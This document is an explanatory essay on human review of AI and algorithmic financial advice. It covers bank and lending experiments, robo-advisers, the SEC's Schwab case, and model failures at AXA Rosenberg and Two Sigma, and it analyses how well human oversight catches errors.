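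The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw its grade and in 70% afterwards. The AI influenced the bankers but did not decide for them, so this was decision support. Adding their judgement did not improve the advice. Bankers working with the AI were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the bankers never met the borrowers and saw only the seven facts that the AI had already used.

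In the second stage, the researchers recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. For each of ten loans, each customer received €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. At least one in ten customers would win a lottery and receive the real outcome of one of their decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned the customers to three groups. The first received the AI's advice. The second received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. The third received the same advice as the second but was told only that it came from a banker. For each loan, the banker's advice was the most common answer the bankers gave after seeing the AI's grade. The researchers excluded seven customers who gave the same answer throughout, which left 45, 42 and 43 in the groups.

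The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of these ten loans, and they disagreed about two. The AI recommended lending €5,000 to a care worker earning €25,000 a year, but the bankers advised against it. The bankers recommended lending €30,000 to an engineer earning €97,200, but the AI advised against it. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers corrected one of the AI's mistakes and made another that the AI had avoided.

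Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, after adjusting for differences such as age and initial decisions. On the four loans for which both groups received identical advice, the unadjusted match rates were 79% and 68%. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and not statistically significant for safer ones. Hiding the AI's role made no detectable difference to how closely customers followed the banker's advice.

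The descriptions of the advisers may have contributed to this result. Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's pay depended on giving advice in their interest, while the AI group read nothing similar. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with more closely matched descriptions and identical advice for everyone. Among the 87 participants they analysed, the banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 7 points, a smaller but still significant effect.

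In the online experiment, the best predictor that Yang and colleagues found of whether participants followed advice was emotional trust, meaning how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser. The banker's involvement raised this trust mainly among people who were unsure of their own decisions. Participants did not follow the banker out of a belief that bankers were more accurate. Before learning who would advise them, they expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time, which was the accuracy the researchers then stated for both advisers.

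### What happens when the AI is wrong

In the branch experiment, customers benefited from following the banker. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher in the group with a banker than in the AI-only group. They calculated this from the logarithm of each payoff, which gives a lot of weight to near-total losses, so the figure does not mean customers ended up with 45% more euros.

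The experiment also provides little evidence about bad advice. The statistical model gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so the six loans on which the groups saw different grades or recommendations add almost nothing to the estimate of the banker's influence. That estimate therefore depends on the other four loans, where the advice was correct. Two borrowers repaid after a recommendation to invest, and two defaulted after a recommendation not to. The online experiment included three loans with wrong advice, but Yang and colleagues break down its results by loan risk and how unsure participants felt, not by whether the advice was right.

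If customers follow a banker because it feels comfortable, they will probably follow bad advice more closely too. Suppose the banker's involvement leads them to follow ten more recommendations in every hundred, whether or not the advice is right. Each decision is a choice between investing and not investing, so a customer who ignores a recommendation does the opposite. If a share *a* of the recommendations is correct, the banker's involvement changes the number of correct decisions by

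10*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 10(2*a* − 1)

When the advice is 70% accurate, customers make four more correct decisions per hundred. At 50% accuracy they gain nothing, and at 40% they make two more mistakes. The financial break-even point is different, because a default usually costs an investor more than missing out on a good loan.

Yang and colleagues give the same warning in general terms: if the AI is unreliable, customers may do worse by trusting the banker than by discounting the AI's advice. In HEC Paris' press release about the study, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), Yang says that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage". The bank can gain that commercial advantage whether or not the AI is reliable, even if the banker's review catches no errors.

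### Whether people and AI decide better together

The bankers' failure to improve on the AI is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which makes results from different tasks comparable. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

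The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

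Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Even with these newer models, they still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, though only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone. The human checks on the agents' work were small, and the studies vary so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular bank or adviser.

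These comparisons set a demanding standard, because a firm often does not know in advance whether its staff or its model will do better. The averages also include many reviewers who had no information that the model lacked.

### When overrides help

In principle, a reviewer can improve on a model that is more accurate than she is if she has information the model doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among professional radiologists. Giving them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did.

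Private information helps only if people use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own forecast and the algorithm's, with the same weights every time, whether or not they knew something useful. The researchers call this "naïve advice-weighting".

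Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 coats and a shop manager would forecast 80. The algorithm is better in ordinary weeks, so she should accept 100, but she averages the two forecasts and orders 90. The next week she learns of a promotion that will add 40 sales. Her own forecast rises to 120, the algorithm's stays at 100, and she orders 110. The best forecast is 140, the algorithm's figure plus the effect of the promotion. She relied on the algorithm too little in the first week and too much in the second, although her weight on its advice was 0.5 both times.

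In the first experiment, this habit raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second, showing participants which facts the algorithm had used cut errors by 25%. In a third, steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for what they privately knew cut errors by 34%.

A field experiment with real credit decisions also found that overrides helped where the model had little information. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that sold to business customers on credit and subscribed to a service whose AI recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit using their "expertise and private information".

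Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and over the next two months they saw a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others. The gain came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. There was no detectable difference for other private companies or for listed ones. The suppliers' files contained the kind of evidence a model may miss, such as a customer's assurance that it would pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

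Payment got worse with the slider for customers that many suppliers competed to serve. Orders also rose much more for suppliers with the slider, so they may have knowingly accepted late payment in exchange for sales. A model trained only to predict late payment would count those overrides as mistakes. Even suppliers without the slider could often depart from the model, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

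*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese lender that brought back human review of its small-business loans. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made all the decisions on these loans. Since then, the AI has made recommendations based on more than 20,000 variables, and a randomly assigned loan officer has made the final decision after an online meeting with the applicant that typically lasts 30 minutes.

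The researchers estimate that, on loans the lender approved in 2024, officers' decisions were on average more profitable than the AI's terms would have been. Officers added more profit when they recorded information such as a family's willingness to help with repayment or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the busiest times of day. Because the study covers only approved loans, it can't show how much money the officers lost by rejecting good borrowers.

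People do not always outperform algorithms on difficult cases. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complex ones. Firms often send the hardest cases to a person, but complexity alone is a poor reason to do so if that person has no information the algorithm lacks.

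Research on stock analysts points the same way, although it did not test human review. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst from company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, and it beat most human analysts. People did better on complex companies whose value lay in intangible assets, while the AI did better when there was a large amount of public information. Combining the two produced better forecasts and, according to the version later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, substantially reduced extreme errors. But the AI made the final forecast in that combination, as conference slides titled *Discussion* point out, so human knowledge can improve a decision even when a person does not make it.

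### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that the law should depend on human reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. Reviewers defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy.

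His second objection is that such policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, while the people who built the tool or chose to use it escape responsibility. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny.

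Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people often cannot refuse, whereas a bank's customers can ignore its advice. But the savings-bank experiment found something close to the problem he raised in his second objection. The banker's involvement made customers more willing to accept the AI's advice but left its accuracy about the same. The customers benefited because that AI was reasonably good, but a bank with a worse one could have reassured its customers in the same way.

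Removing the reviewer may not improve decisions either, because people at the Chinese lender and among the suppliers with the slider added information that the model lacked. A regulator that accepts Green's argument could still allow human review, provided the firm shows that its reviewers catch errors.

### Designing a review that catches errors

One option is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less. The savings bank also collected its bankers' own answers first, and the bankers then disagreed with the AI in 30% of cases. This didn't improve the advice, so the procedure can preserve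 independent judgement without ensuring that it is good. Reviewers also have to do the whole assessment by hand, which removes much of the time saved by the tool.

Planted errors are useful for testing reviewers and may also keep them alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of a good AI faces the same problem, because she rarely sees a mistake. Planting errors gives her more mistakes to find, though it is uncertain how well results from luggage images apply to investment advice.

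Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened CVs less well.

The Chinese lender requires its officers to record reasons for each decision. Chen and colleagues found that officers who wrote longer comments and recorded more soft information added more profit. This is only a correlation, and an officer who has learned something useful has more to write. A firm can use the records to check whether officers override the algorithm because they have new facts or because they dislike it.

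The value of human review also depends on how the firm evaluates its reviewers. In July 2024, the same lender began explicitly including loan quality in officers' performance evaluations. After the change, soft information added more value and personal ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more.

Reviewers may also need to see the reasons for a tool's recommendation. In a field experiment on loan evaluations, Tian Lu of Arizona State University varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing these factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more accurate. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Those who disagreed too often made decisions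 worse.

Explanations of AI advice may help reviewers only if they later learn whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found that combinations of human and AI beat the better of the two when people received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, but did worse when people received explanations without feedback. Learning this way is difficult in long-term investing because feedback comes slowly. The savings bank's loans ran for three or five years, and a pension adviser may retire before her clients do.

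In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) propose a more radical design, in which the tool advises an expert only when the expected benefit justifies the time she would spend on the advice. To estimate that benefit, the tool learns where she is weak and how readily she accepts advice. It outperformed conventional AI advisers in tests that combined real data with simulated human behaviour. However, it complicates oversight because the tool determines which cases the expert reconsiders.

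### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

All of these designs assume that the reviewer can do the job without the tool, but a study of doctors in Poland suggests that this ability may fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked at four centres that had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

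The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It also covered only a few months, too short to show whether the effect lasts or whether practice without the AI reverses it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Paying participants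 for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The 15-point fall is good evidence of decision substitution but not of lost skill, since the same people might have solved the puzzles without the chatbot a minute later. The colonoscopy study is closer to a test of lost skill because it measured how well doctors performed once they no longer had the AI.

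No one appears to have published a comparable measurement of investment professionals. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that stock analysts narrowed the gap with the AI over time, especially when their employers had built up AI capabilities, but those analysts may have been using the new tools. To detect a loss of skill, a firm could withdraw the tool from randomly chosen advisers for a few weeks and compare their recommendations with those they made before they used it.

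When the Chinese lender reintroduced human judgement in 2023, it hired experienced officers from other financial institutions rather than bringing back the officers who had made its decisions before the automated period. This approach works only as long as other institutions still train such officers.

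## Robo-advisers: handing over the portfolio openly

A robo-adviser is a regulated service that builds a portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire and manages it automatically. The client openly delegates investment decisions to the service. The five largest US robo-advisers managed $283 billion in 2020, up from about $30 billion in 2015 (Reher and Sokolinski, *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, 2024).

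The best argument for delegating is that people often fail to act on good advice. In the South Korean pension experiment, participants' decisions reflected only 37% of the difference between two recommendations. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, cite a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) in which very few German households followed the unbiased advice they received. Rossi and Utkus conclude that automatic implementation is crucial for advice to work. A robo-adviser implements the whole recommendation, so the client's results depend heavily on how the firm arrives at it.

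### From questionnaire to portfolio

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe a standard sequence in *Agentic AI*. The client answers questions about her finances, goals, time horizon and attitude to risk. An algorithm uses her answers to put her in a risk category, and each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and usually track an index at low cost. The software buys the funds, invests later deposits and rebalances the portfolio by trading to restore the target proportions after prices move.

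When Reher and Sokolinski studied Wealthfront, a US firm with no human advisers, it gave each client one of 20 risk scores. The score alone determined the client's allocation across ten ETFs, so two clients with the same score got the same portfolio.

Suppose a client's target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and she starts with $10,000. If shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, she has $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares make up 64% of the total. The software sells $480 of shares and buys bonds with the money. Many people would hesitate to sell an investment that had just done well.

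Human judgement remains in the designers' assumptions and the client's answers. A textbook formula for dividing money between shares and a safe asset shows how much depends on both:

portion in shares = expected extra return on shares ÷ (risk aversion × variance of shares)

The firm estimates risk aversion from the questionnaire and squares volatility to get variance. With an expected extra return of 5%, volatility of 18% and risk aversion of 3, the client should hold 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324), or 51%, in shares. A designer who expects an extra return of 4% would put 41% of the same client's portfolio in shares. If the expected extra return stays at 5% but her answers suggest a risk aversion of 2, the share rises to 77%. Commercial models cover more assets and add constraints, but they still depend on such assumptions.

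Researchers who audited US and European services between about 2018 and 2020 found that these choices varied a lot. According to Gamba and colleagues, some questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category, and platforms could give a client the same risk label but substantially different portfolios. Default settings also mattered. In a study by Bräuer (2021), investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the platform's default of 50%, and first-time users were the least likely to change it.

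Decision substitution can therefore occur even in an openly delegated service. The client knowingly hands over the trading but formally chooses how much risk to take. If she would have accepted any default risk level, the firm made that choice too.

### What happened to investors' portfolios

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that came close to delegation. In July 2015, an Indian brokerage gave its clients a "portfolio optimizer", which used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix of shares with the best balance of risk and return. The mix could include the client's existing holdings and up to 15 other heavily traded stocks. The client still had to place the trades, but could do so with one click.

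Clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, on average. Their portfolios became less volatile and performed better relative to the market. Clients who already held more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve. The disposition effect, the habit of selling winning stocks while holding on to losing ones, fell by about 30% among users in general.

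These are before-and-after comparisons, and someone who tries an optimiser may have been about to reorganise her portfolio anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used the brokerage's phone records from days when its human advisers rang clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed the call. Users who had held few stocks again diversified more, but the researchers detected no fall in volatility. This comparison may still overstate the tool's benefits, because the clients who used it had agreed to try it, even if answering the phone was a matter of luck.

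Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, the largest US robo-adviser at the time, placed its clients' trades itself. Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining between 2015 and 2017. The clients' median portfolio was worth about $408,000. A human adviser explained the plan before each client accepted it. An algorithm then checked the portfolio every quarter and traded if it had drifted too far from its target.

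The table shows clients' average portfolios before and after they joined. The categories overlap because, for example, an index fund can also be international.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash and money market funds | 19% | 2% |
| Annual fund charges | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Clients' Sharpe ratios rose by 16%, mainly because their portfolios became less risky. Expected returns fell slightly. The clients who gained most had previously held few shares, few index funds or few international investments. Rossi and Utkus also estimate that clients saved six hours of work on their portfolios, worth roughly $450 a year.

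Most clients also paid Vanguard an advisory fee of 0.30%, which exceeded the saving on fund charges. On a $400,000 account, fund charges fall from $920 to $400 a year, but the advisory fee adds $1,200. Rossi and Utkus caution that their results are descriptive, because clients chose whether to join.

In France, an asset manager added a robo-adviser to workplace savings plans in August 2017. It recommended a mix of the funds that the employer already offered, applied it if the employee agreed, and sent an alert if her portfolio later drifted too far. She could ignore the alerts or change her holdings at any time. In *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that annual returns rose by 3.45 percentage points for subscribers with small portfolios and 2.03 points for those with large ones. After allowing for who signed up, they estimate that the gap in returns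 between richer and poorer investors shrank by 37%.

Men gained 2.86 points and women 1.97. The two groups had earned about the same before, but men earned 0.43 points more afterwards. The algorithm did not use gender, but it recommended fewer shares to women because they reported less tolerance for risk. Women were also less likely to subscribe. Holding more shares brings more risk as well as higher expected returns, so some of these women may have got what they wanted. The gap is more worrying if women's answers to the questionnaire reflected a lack of confidence rather than a dislike of risk, a possibility that Bianchi and Brière raise.

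The French data also weaken the case for full delegation. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (2024), Bianchi and Brière estimate that automatic rebalancing would have produced only slightly higher returns than leaving subscribers in control. But subscribers were a receptive minority. By November 2018, about 190,000 employees had started signing up and fewer than 15,000 had subscribed.

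### The alternative to a robo-adviser

Many people with modest savings never pay for human advice, a problem known in the UK as the advice gap. Traditional wealth managers often require more money than these people have. Without a robo-adviser, these savers would realistically either put together a portfolio themselves or not invest at all.

Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500 on 7 July 2015, which allowed Reher and Sokolinski to test whether less wealthy people wanted the service. They defined the middle class as people with roughly $1,000 to $42,000 in liquid assets, the second and third fifths of the US distribution. Before the cut, over half of Wealthfront's middle-class clients had started with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to invest less. Among clients who joined after the cut, the middle-class share was about double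 the share among existing clients, a difference of 16 percentage points. The number of wealthier clients did not jump in the same way, and the poorest fifth still stayed away.

To estimate the benefit, Reher and Sokolinski modelled how investors would fare with Wealthfront's portfolios and with the ones they managed themselves. Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher and were much better diversified. For new clients, the lower minimum was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption, roughly the same as spending 0.8% more every year for life. The gain was 1.7% for people over 55 but 0.6% for those under 35, many of whom would soon have saved $5,000 anyway.

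These gains come from a model, so they do not measure how much wealth clients went on to accumulate. Many people in the sample had already invested in shares. Reher and Sokolinski think less experienced investors would gain more from the service but be less likely to join.

The access argument is persuasive when the firm designs a sensible portfolio. But a client with no other source of advice would find it hard to notice if the firm had designed the portfolio partly for its own benefit.

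### Schwab's cash allocation

On 13 June 2022, the SEC charged three subsidiaries of the US broker Charles Schwab with misleading clients of its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The service charged no advisory fee but held part of each client's money in cash. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) explains that Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

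From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Its own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, holding that cash would earn clients less for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

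The subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid gains and interest, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*, Schwab said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash. That can be a fair exchange, since the firm has to earn money somehow, but clients need to know what they are giving up.

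Consider a $50,000 account with 10% in cash. Assume that the cash pays 0.5% a year, the other investments return 6%, and a money market fund, which is nearly as safe as cash, pays 2%. These are illustrative figures, not Schwab's. The annual cost of the cash is

cost = account value × portion in cash × (return on the alternative − interest on the cash)

If the client would otherwise have invested the cash like the rest of her account, holding it costs her 50,000 × 0.10 × (0.06 − 0.005) = $275 a year. After ten years, she has about $85,000 instead of $89,500. But part of that $275 is the price of safety, because cash does not lose value when markets crash. If she would otherwise have put the cash in the money market fund, holding it costs her 50,000 × 0.10 × (0.02 − 0.005) = $75 a year. An advisory fee of 0.25% would cost her $125 a year. Whether the "free" service is cheaper therefore depends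 on what she would otherwise have done with the cash.

The client could see the cash in her account, but no statement listed the return she had missed. If her account typically gains or loses 10% in a year, that $5,000 change is 18 times the $275 cost. Holding some cash also looks prudent, and Schwab had told her that it used a careful method to set the amount. She had probably chosen a robo-adviser to avoid having to check such things.

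Schwab's clients knowingly delegated the trading but did not know how the firm set the cash level, so their delegation was less open than it appeared. To expose the problem, someone had to examine how Schwab had designed the portfolios. Measuring override rates or planting errors would not have worked, because there was no reviewer to test.

The SEC's case concerned what Schwab told clients, and the settlement terms it announced did not require Schwab to hold less cash. The SEC's later proposal on predictive data analytics, since withdrawn, would have targeted the conflict of interest itself. Clients had brought a class action alleging a breach of fiduciary duty, but a federal judge in California dismissed it six days before the settlement, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022).

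### Whether an algorithm can meet a duty of care

Firms that offer robo-advice in the United States must follow the same securities laws as other advisers, as Caspi, Felber and Gillis explain in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*. A firm owes each client suitable advice and a fiduciary duty even if no employee ever looks at her portfolio. Schwab's conflict of interest concerned the duty of loyalty, which is one part of that fiduciary duty. The other part, the duty of care, depends on knowing the client's aims, needs and tolerance for risk.

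Legal writers disagree about whether a questionnaire can satisfy the duty of care. Caspi and colleagues cite Fein (2015), who argues that preset questions can miss vital information and that software overlooks details that would come up in conversation. An investor might describe herself as patient and comfortable with risk, and mention her house deposit only when an adviser asks what the money is for. Fein and other critics also think clients need a human to guide them through a market crash.

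Ji (2017), whom Caspi and colleagues also cite, replies that the extent of the duty depends on what the adviser and client have agreed. On this view, a client who signs up for an automated portfolio has not hired someone to plan all her finances. This is convincing as long as the firm still asks about anything that could make the portfolio unsuitable, such as when she needs the money.

Human advisers may also be less attentive than critics of robo-advice tend to assume. Reher and Sokolinski cite research showing that human advisers often give generic recommendations and sometimes recommend inferior products that pay them commission. A client saving for a house deposit may be better protected by a standard form that includes a question about when she will need the money than by a friendly conversation in which the subject never comes up.

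Out-of-date answers are a more serious problem. If a client decides, two years after joining, to buy a house, the software will keep rebalancing towards her old target until she updates her answers. The firm can ask her to confirm them every year or, as Vanguard does, give her access to a human adviser. Rossi and Utkus suggest that human advisers may make clients more likely to join Vanguard's service and less likely to leave, but this does not show that the advisers make portfolios more suitable.

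Explaining the portfolio to clients may not help much either. Gamba and colleagues cite a study by Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) in which explanations sometimes increased trust in a robo-adviser's recommendation without improving understanding of it.

Regulators can test a robo-adviser's fixed rules more easily than the judgement of a human adviser or an AI agent that trades on each customer's instructions. They can fill in the questionnaire as fictional clients, change one answer at a time and see whether the portfolio changes. If a client who needs her money in three years gets the same portfolio as one who needs it in 30, the firm probably has a suitability problem. It can then correct the rule for all its clients at once.

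## Funds run by models: AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and the K1 dispute

Some professional fund managers advertise that a model chooses their trades. The client openly delegates to the firm, which delegates to its model, but the client still relies on people to check the model, control who can change it and speak up when it goes wrong. The SEC found that people failed to do this at two US firms, AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma. In a third case, a Hong Kong investor and the manager Tyndaris settled their dispute over a trading system called K1 before a court could decide it.

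### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

AXA Rosenberg, based in California, managed money for institutions. Its model processed company accounts, news and industry data, and made investment decisions "largely without human interaction", according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The firm's managers used no other tool to choose investments.

The model had three parts. The Alpha Model assessed companies on their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated specific risk, which affects one company, and common factor risk, which affects many. A factory fire is a specific risk, while a fall in the oil price is a common factor risk for every oil producer. The Optimizer then weighed the two models' outputs against each other and recommended a portfolio for each client, measured against a benchmark such as the S&P 500.

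In April 2007, the firm introduced a new Risk Model. Some of its components sent the Optimizer decimals and others sent percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before comparing the figures. The two programmers who linked the systems made a mistake that prevented this conversion. A common factor risk of 20% would have arrived as 0.20, which the Optimizer would have read as 0.20%.

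In the textbook formula from the section on robo-advisers, a lower variance leads to a larger position. Suppose a group of oil shares has a specific risk of 5% and a common factor risk of 20%. If the two are independent, the variance is the sum of their squares, 5² + 20² = 425. The error turns the 20% into 0.2%, so the variance becomes 5² + 0.2² = 25.04. If nothing else changes, the formula gives a position about 17 times as large. These figures are illustrative, and real optimisers usually cap each position, but the example shows how the error could push a portfolio into one industry while its estimated risk stayed low.

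Clients complained that their portfolios were performing badly and held too much in certain industries. But nobody independent of the programmers had checked their code, and the firm's simulations before the launch had missed the mistake. An employee found it in June 2009, when he compared the next version of the Risk Model with the current one. By then the firm had used the faulty code for more than two years.

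### How the firm concealed the error

The employee wanted to fix the code immediately, but a senior official overruled him. A second SEC order, *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), identifies the official as the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had programmed the original model. Rosenberg said the correction should wait for the new Risk Model. He told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and not to inform the global chief investment officer.

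A team in London that reported to that officer was already testing the model because of the clients' complaints. In early September, as the team came close to finding the error, some of Rosenberg's colleagues admitted that it existed. On 24 September, the firm's Investment Committee approved a change that fixed it for US portfolios. Some members did not know that there was an error or that the change was meant to correct it. They formally controlled the model but could not judge a problem that their colleagues had hidden from them.

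AXA Rosenberg had told clients that this committee reviewed and approved changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. In July 2009, the firm blamed one client's poor results on market volatility. In August, it told another client that the model's common factor controls were working. In October, when a director asked about the model's performance, Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

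The firm's policy required staff to tell senior management about any breakdown in risk controls that cost $25,000, but no employee told the chief executive until late November. The firm informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and its clients two weeks later.

The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216,806,864. The consultancy Cornerstone Research calculated this figure by estimating the extra common factor risk in each account every month and its effect on returns. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay the full amount and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg agreed to a $2.5 million penalty, and the SEC barred him from the industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC (2012) later credited a former senior executive with substantial cooperation in the investigation.

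### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager in New York, kept some of its models' settings, or parameters, in a database that many employees could read and overwrite. An employee could therefore change a model that was already trading clients' money without anyone's approval.

Two Sigma staff had recognised weaknesses in the firm's models by March 2019, according to the SEC (2025), but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

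The SEC faulted the firm for failing to adopt written policies to address the weaknesses and failing to supervise the employee. Delay in such a case is understandable, though not excusable. A gap in access controls does no harm until someone exploits it, and closing it slows down everyone who uses the database.

Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Part of the case concerned the SEC's whistleblower rule, because the firm had required departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. This requirement could discourage the people most likely to know about a fault in a model from reporting it.

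In September 2025, US prosecutors charged the employee, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the indictment alleges that Wu used part of his pay to buy a multimillion-dollar apartment in Manhattan and that, after the firm discovered his tampering, he changed the models again to hide it. The SEC made findings about the firm's controls, but the charges against Wu are allegations.

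At AXA Rosenberg, only the founder and a small group of trusted colleagues could see all of the code, so few people could find a mistake. Two Sigma had almost the opposite problem, with too many people able to change the settings. It would be safer to let many employees inspect a model but require a second person to approve any change.

### Why errors surface late

When a firm routinely executes a model's trades, its staff no longer need an opinion about each one. This saves a lot of work, but it also removes the check that forming those opinions provided. A manager who picks shares herself knows roughly why a client owns so many oil companies, and if she has no good reason, she may notice before the client does. At AXA Rosenberg, clients complained about their exposure to certain industries before the people who maintained the model knew about the fault.

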